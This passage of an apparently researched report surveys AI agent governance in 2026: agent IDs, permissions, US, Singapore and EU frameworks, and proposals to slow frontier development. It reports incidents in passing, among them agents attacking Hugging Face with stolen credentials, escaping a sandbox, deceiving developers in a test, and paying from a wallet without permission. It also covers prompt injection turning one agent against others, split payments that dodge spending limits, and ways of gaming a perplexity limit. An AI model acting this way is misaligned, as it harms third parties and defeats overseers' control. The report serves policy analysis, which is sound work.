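A permanent ID would let websites recognise the same agent across sites, much as cookies let them track people. A personal agent's activity reveals a lot about its owner, so advertisers could use the ID to target the agent with offers. Attackers could use it to pick out agents with valuable access, and governments could demand the owners' names. Reference codes reveal less in routine use, but they work only if AI companies keep searchable logs of what their customers' agents read.

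An agent could show a shop an ID number that doesn't reveal its owner, while a trusted intermediary keeps the owner's name and releases it only under set conditions. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and says that services should still admit agents without them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warns that collecting such data could also concentrate power.

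This seems a sensible balance, since requiring an ID to read web pages would greatly reduce privacy and prevent little harm. It would leave some gaps, however, such as old wikis with almost no users, which are unlikely ever to require an ID.

### Permissions, approvals and spending limits

Permissions can limit damage in advance, whereas IDs mostly help after something has gone wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets access only to what its task requires. For example, a user who wants an agent to buy a software licence could give it a card number that works only at one approved software seller, for up to $150. An order for gift cards would then fail, even if something the agent read had led it to place the order.

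Spending limits that apply to each payment separately are easy to get around. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe an agent that makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Under a limit of $5,000 per payment, all $24,000 would go through. A daily limit would catch this. They propose software that also looks for suspicious sequences, but they have not yet measured how well it works.

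Limits on individual agents also miss harm that many agents cause together. If a shared flaw makes 10,000 agents each waste $100, the total is $1 million, but no single agent has done anything unusual. Only a company that sees many agents' payments could notice the pattern.

Designers usually require human approval for actions that are hard to undo, even though people tire of giving it and tend to trust the machine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares frequent or complicated requests to terms of service, which people rarely read. These are good reasons to expect careless approvals, but they do not show how often users of today's agents approve something harmful. OpenAI found that most users of its health feature had turned off repeated requests. This shows that people dislike being asked, which is a slightly different problem from approving carelessly.

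The number of approval requests an agent makes probably matters a lot. Suppose it makes 20 a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 100 days, among almost 2,000 harmless ones. If the agent asks only before steps that are hard to undo, it might make two requests a day. As long as these still include all the harmful ones, one in 200 will be harmful, and the user will have a tenth as many to read.

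Someone also needs to be able to stop many agents at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "agent channels", which give agents a separate entrance to a website. In the earlier example of the false report about an airline, the airline could have closed its agent channel for an hour while it denied the story, without shutting out human customers. But agents that can operate an ordinary browser have little reason to use such a channel unless it is faster or more reliable.

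Companies have begun to sell some of these controls. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's new platform combines software controls on an agent's identity, authority and access with optional monitoring by hardware.

### The United States, Singapore and the European Union

The three approaches in this table differ most in whether anyone has to follow them.

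| | US practices for agent incidents | GovTech Singapore's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Companies whose AI systems the Act covers |
| What it asks for | Limited access, monitoring, fast shutdown and reports of incidents | Stricter controls on agents that can do more | Telling people they are dealing with an AI, with more duties for high-risk systems later |
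| Enforcement | None | The organisation's own checks | Fines |

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. It first asked for comments on agents' security and on how to identify and authorise them, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST also planned sessions with people from finance, health care and education. In late October, NIST was still publishing blog posts on the principles of agent identity, such as Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

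The more detailed American guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on October 16 by NIST, the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which protects civilian networks). "Super intelligence" here covers systems that most people would call AI agents. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, many of which address what went wrong in July. The agencies advise organisations to limit agents to intended communication channels, route any internet access through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to often find and exploit security flaws. They also recommend telling agents clearly what is out of bounds, which the British institute had failed to do.

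These practices are useful, but a company can ignore them. That same week, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, helped to write a framework for organisations that use agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) bases the controls on what an agent can do instead of on which tools it has. An agent that can make payments or operate a whole computer therefore needs more controls than one that can only search the web. This suits general-purpose tools well, because a rule about payment tools would not cover an agent that pays through a browser. The organisation lists the ways each ability could cause harm and chooses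 controls for them. Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even with several controls in place.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the three that is law. Under the Act, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI, but this does little for tracing. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that they may still not know which AI it is. Khoo and colleagues say the Act sets out broad principles without examining specific technical measures. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Muse will have been available for almost 15 months by the first of those dates.

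The SIPRI essay found no framework that required AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents, or even gave them a way to do so.

### Which incidents the rules would have reached

Under the American practices, organisations should tell affected parties, the government and the public about a "control incident". NIST, NSA and CISA define this as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits or safeguards its operator set. The definition doesn't require harm to an outsider. It excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instruction.

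The table applies this definition to cases from 2026, all of which happened before the practices came out. The last column is an estimate of how much agent IDs would have helped.

| Incident | Control incident? | Would IDs have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not, since the agents were already using stolen credentials |
| OpenAI's agents post on DseWiki | Yes | Yes, if their posts had carried IDs, because the moderator could have contacted OpenAI |
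| A Mythos 5 agent deceives developers in the British test | Yes | Perhaps, if GitHub had required IDs and linked the fake accounts |
| An OpenAI model pays from a wallet without permission | Yes | No, because a payment needs only the wallet's key |
| An attacker uses agents against Mexican government agencies | No, because a person directed them | Perhaps, because the models ran on companies' servers |
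| A researcher's planted "holidays" make Ash attack other agents | No, because this was prompt injection | No, because everyone already knew whose agent Ash was |

If OpenAI had followed these practices in June, it would have told DseWiki's moderator, the government and the public about the posts instead of waiting for outsiders to find them. But voluntary practices might not have changed its decision, since OpenAI could have disclosed the episode without them and did not.

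The United States is also preparing a rule on cyberattacks in general, which would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, but the rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Neither this rule nor the EU's postponed high-risk duties could have applied to any of the incidents in the table.

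Even once the American rule is in force, most reports under it will come from victims. If an agent breaks into a power company, the company will have to report the attack, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible. A company whose agents spend weeks writing on an abandoned wiki would probably not have to report it, because a wiki is not critical infrastructure.

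## Proposals to slow down or not to build fully autonomous agents

IDs, permissions and reporting rules are designed for a world in which companies keep releasing agents. Some researchers argue that nobody should build the most autonomous agents, while others, including many who work at AI companies, would build them more slowly.

### Five levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues rank AI systems by how much the model, rather than a person, controls what the program does. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in 2026.

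| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces text that has no effect on the program | Everything the program does |
| Router | Chooses between paths that a programmer wrote | How each path works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and what to enter into it | What kinds of thing the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist |
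| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing beyond the original request |

When a user wants to change a flight, a router can only pass the message to the right department. A multi-step agent can search, email and pay with the tools it has. If a fully autonomous agent has no tool for the airline's website, it can write one.

Mistakes matter more with each level of autonomy. A simple processor's error is just a wrong answer on a screen, but the same error can make a tool-calling system pick the wrong tool, and a multi-step agent may base all its later steps on it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody checks its work, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time.

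Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy also has benefits. For example, an agent that guides a blind person on a busy staircase is more useful if it needs less help. They oppose building agents with the highest level of autonomy because an agent that is completely free to write and run code might override human control. They think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

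It is unclear which agents this would rule out. The top level in the table covers any model that writes and runs new code, which coding agents do routinely. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition would allow a coding agent in a secure sandbox. But OpenAI thought its July agents were in a secure sandbox, so developers may not learn that an agent is fully autonomous until it escapes.

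The levels also don't account for what an agent can access through its tools. A multi-step agent with an unlimited payment card could do more harm than a code-writing agent with no internet access. Singapore's framework handles this better because it sets controls according to what an agent can do. Still, the proposal is practical in one respect, because a company can restrict an agent to tools that people have written and checked. But the market has been moving towards general-purpose tools that operate a whole computer.

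### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a powerful AI that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories by their probability.

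Such a system could check what agents propose to do. Suppose a personal agent wants to email a scan of its user's passport to an address that claims to belong to an airline. With invented figures, the Scientist AI might weigh two theories:

- **The request is genuine.** This has a probability of 90%, and sending the scan would then carry a 0.1% risk of serious harm.
- **The request is a prompt injection.** This has a probability of 10%, and the risk of serious harm would then be 60%.

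The total risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 6.1%. If the user has set a limit of 1%, the system blocks the email. A checker that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system to speed up scientific research and to help people build even more capable AI safely. They think it would be safer than an agent because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and gain power, while a system that only estimates probabilities has no such goal. They also argue that it would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, which it should then approximate more closely.

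Predictions can still affect the world. If a trusted system forecast that an airline would go bankrupt, customers might cancel their tickets and make the forecast come true. The proposed remedy is to have the system predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence.

The hardest part may be keeping people from turning a Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would probably make the most money and have a program carry out each answer. Auto-GPT did much the same with GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system block harmful answers, but that works only if the operator leaves the copy switched on.

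An agent might also emerge inside the system during training. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. But their argument about a single best solution applies to perfect training, and a real model would only approximate that solution. Developers might struggle to tell whether its remaining errors were harmless.

A Scientist AI also probably couldn't compete with agents. It gives probabilities, which are of little use to a customer who wants to rebook a flight. Agents also already do a lot of research, including the proof by Anthropic's team of a thousand agents, although Bengio and colleagues argue that research doesn't need them. The most commercially promising use of a Scientist AI is checking agents' actions, because companies could add it to products they already sell. But it would miss some harms caused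 by many actions that each look safe on their own, like the cancellations in the example of the false report about an airline.

### The letter from AI company employees

In 2026, many of the people who build the most capable models came to support slowing down. In June, OpenAI's leaders wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder.

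On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The number soon reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

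The letter asked for American backing of international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this choice and the use of "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown". The cautious wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also means their number doesn't show how many employees wanted a slowdown that summer.

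Companies that want to slow down still have reasons not to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other but both would be better off if neither did. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put rough numbers on this. A company that thinks rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if it leads, but only 60% if a rival does, would expect stopping alone to make things worse.

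If two companies each believe this about themselves, both keep going, although they can't both be right. Suppose slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%. Both would prefer that, but only if each could check that the other was slowing down. This is why the letter's request for technical tools is important.

The letter asked governments for help. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, in a separate letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

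### What the companies did

On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after the July incident. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited, as a reason for slowing down, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month and later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

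Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

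In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would rather slow it down, and proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

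One reader of the announcement asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and called the natural gap before the next set a safety measure. Another replied that an employee would probably expose this. Outside evaluators would be a better safeguard than whistleblowers, and METR's staff at Anthropic may have enough access to check.

### How much time the delays gain

Using its model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate assumes that the company's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can use any better training methods they find once the training run starts, which presumably makes up most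 of the lost time.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the research itself. Gould and Bostock (2026) also estimated their effects in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | None |
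| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same milestones | 126 days until superintelligence, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect stays modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

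Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his waiting period would gain about a third of a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research, but as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to learn to align very capable AI, and nobody has good evidence on that.

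Even a delay of a few days could be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks well. Better protection for a model's weights would help no matter how soon the next model arrives. METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because of their limited abilities, so safeguards need to improve before those limits disappear.

### Limits measured by perplexity

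In November, OpenAI proposed a way for companies to slow down together. Stanciuc (2026) reported on November 23, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested common limits on AI development. A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could show that their safeguards were good enough.

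The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the *n* correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models. This has an advantage over limiting computing power, because perplexity would also reflect better training methods, which can make a model more capable without more computing.

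Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity would be easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer could make a model with a perplexity of 8 give one correct token in every hundred a probability of only one in a million. If nothing else changes, the model's perplexity rises to about 9, so it looks weaker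 although it is almost as useful. Auditors would need to inspect the training data and methods to catch this.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is especially important for agents. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, but much of the behaviour behind the July attack came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded agents for persistence and sometimes for cheating. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will have more reason to expand reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think further training of current pretrained models could plausibly produce an AI that fully automates AI research.

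They also expect that companies would keep finding better methods while a limit was in place, and could leap ahead once it rose. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gains time and the companies could improve a flawed standard later. They want a third party to decide whether companies have complied, which Pachocki's post did not provide for. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is more critical and calls OpenAI's "evolving limits" a fancy way of saying that there are none. That criticism is fair as long as the companies can raise the limits whenever they like.

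### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Companies can also slow down by not releasing models they have built, but withholding a model does not make it safe. OpenAI never planned to sell the research model that ran most of the agents in the July attack. An internal model may also have access to valuable computers and research that no customer's agent could reach.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a related criticism of rules that stop a company only when it can't show that a model is safe to deploy. Thieves could steal a company's training methods even if it never deployed a dangerous model. Waiting until the last moment to slow down is also risky if nobody knows how well the methods for slowing down work. Westover would therefore start slowing AI research earlier. Amodei's proposed law partly does this by letting the government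 block internal training and use as well as sales.

### The case against slowing down

A slowdown delays AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei, who started out as a biologist, entered the field because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. People with serious illnesses could die waiting for treatments that faster development would have produced.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe and how long the benefits of AI would last without one. Suppose a one-year delay lowers that chance by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would end all the benefits. If every year of benefits counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when they would otherwise last more than 100 years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might reject the delay, while someone who cares about later generations would probably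 accept it. Both should reject a delay that doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

A more immediate objection is that rivals might not stop. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the best open-weight models are also only months behind commercial ones. If the leading companies stopped for a year and nobody else did, the most capable agents might soon run on models that no one can withdraw.

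But Lifland and colleagues point out that slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. Chinese companies could still make their own discoveries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to set a good example as a leading developer.

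Limits could also concentrate power, which OpenAI says competition helps prevent. If a few companies write the rules, they may choose limits that suit them and burden newcomers with expensive audits. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about restricting AI to a few companies. But a limit that binds only the most capable models could instead spread power by giving everyone else time to catch up. A public body would be a better choice than the leading companies to set the limits, though it would also have great power.

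Finally, companies learn from deployment. TechRadar reported Altman as saying that OpenAI will "learn quickly and course correct". Laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that millions of customers do, and OpenAI says that two months with higher-paying subscribers made its Dots more reliable. This is a strong argument for small, gradual releases, but it is much weaker for failures that are rare and affect many agents at once, because companies may learn from them only after the damage is large. Companies also have to act on what they learn, which OpenAI failed to do when staff found the message board in June.

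### Personal agents in the same months

None of this slowed the release of personal agents. Meta launched Muse six weeks after its employees and others published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. OpenAI launched Dots six weeks after announcing its pause in training. It opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan two days after Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI.

The companies' positions may be consistent. Their proposals concern training more capable models, and a personal agent can run on a cheaper one that already exists. Someone who thinks the main danger is superintelligence can want to slow research and still sell millions of assistants for tasks such as booking flights.

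However, some of the risks of mass deployment would remain even if no company ever trained a more capable model. Ten million agents could still share a flaw or all be misled by the same false report, and a perplexity limit would leave every existing agent on sale. To address these risks, companies would have to slow deployment itself, for example by adding users in stages and waiting for the results of group tests before adding more. OpenAI's gradual release of Dots came fairly close to this, but the main obstacle OpenAI described to a mass release was the cost of computing.
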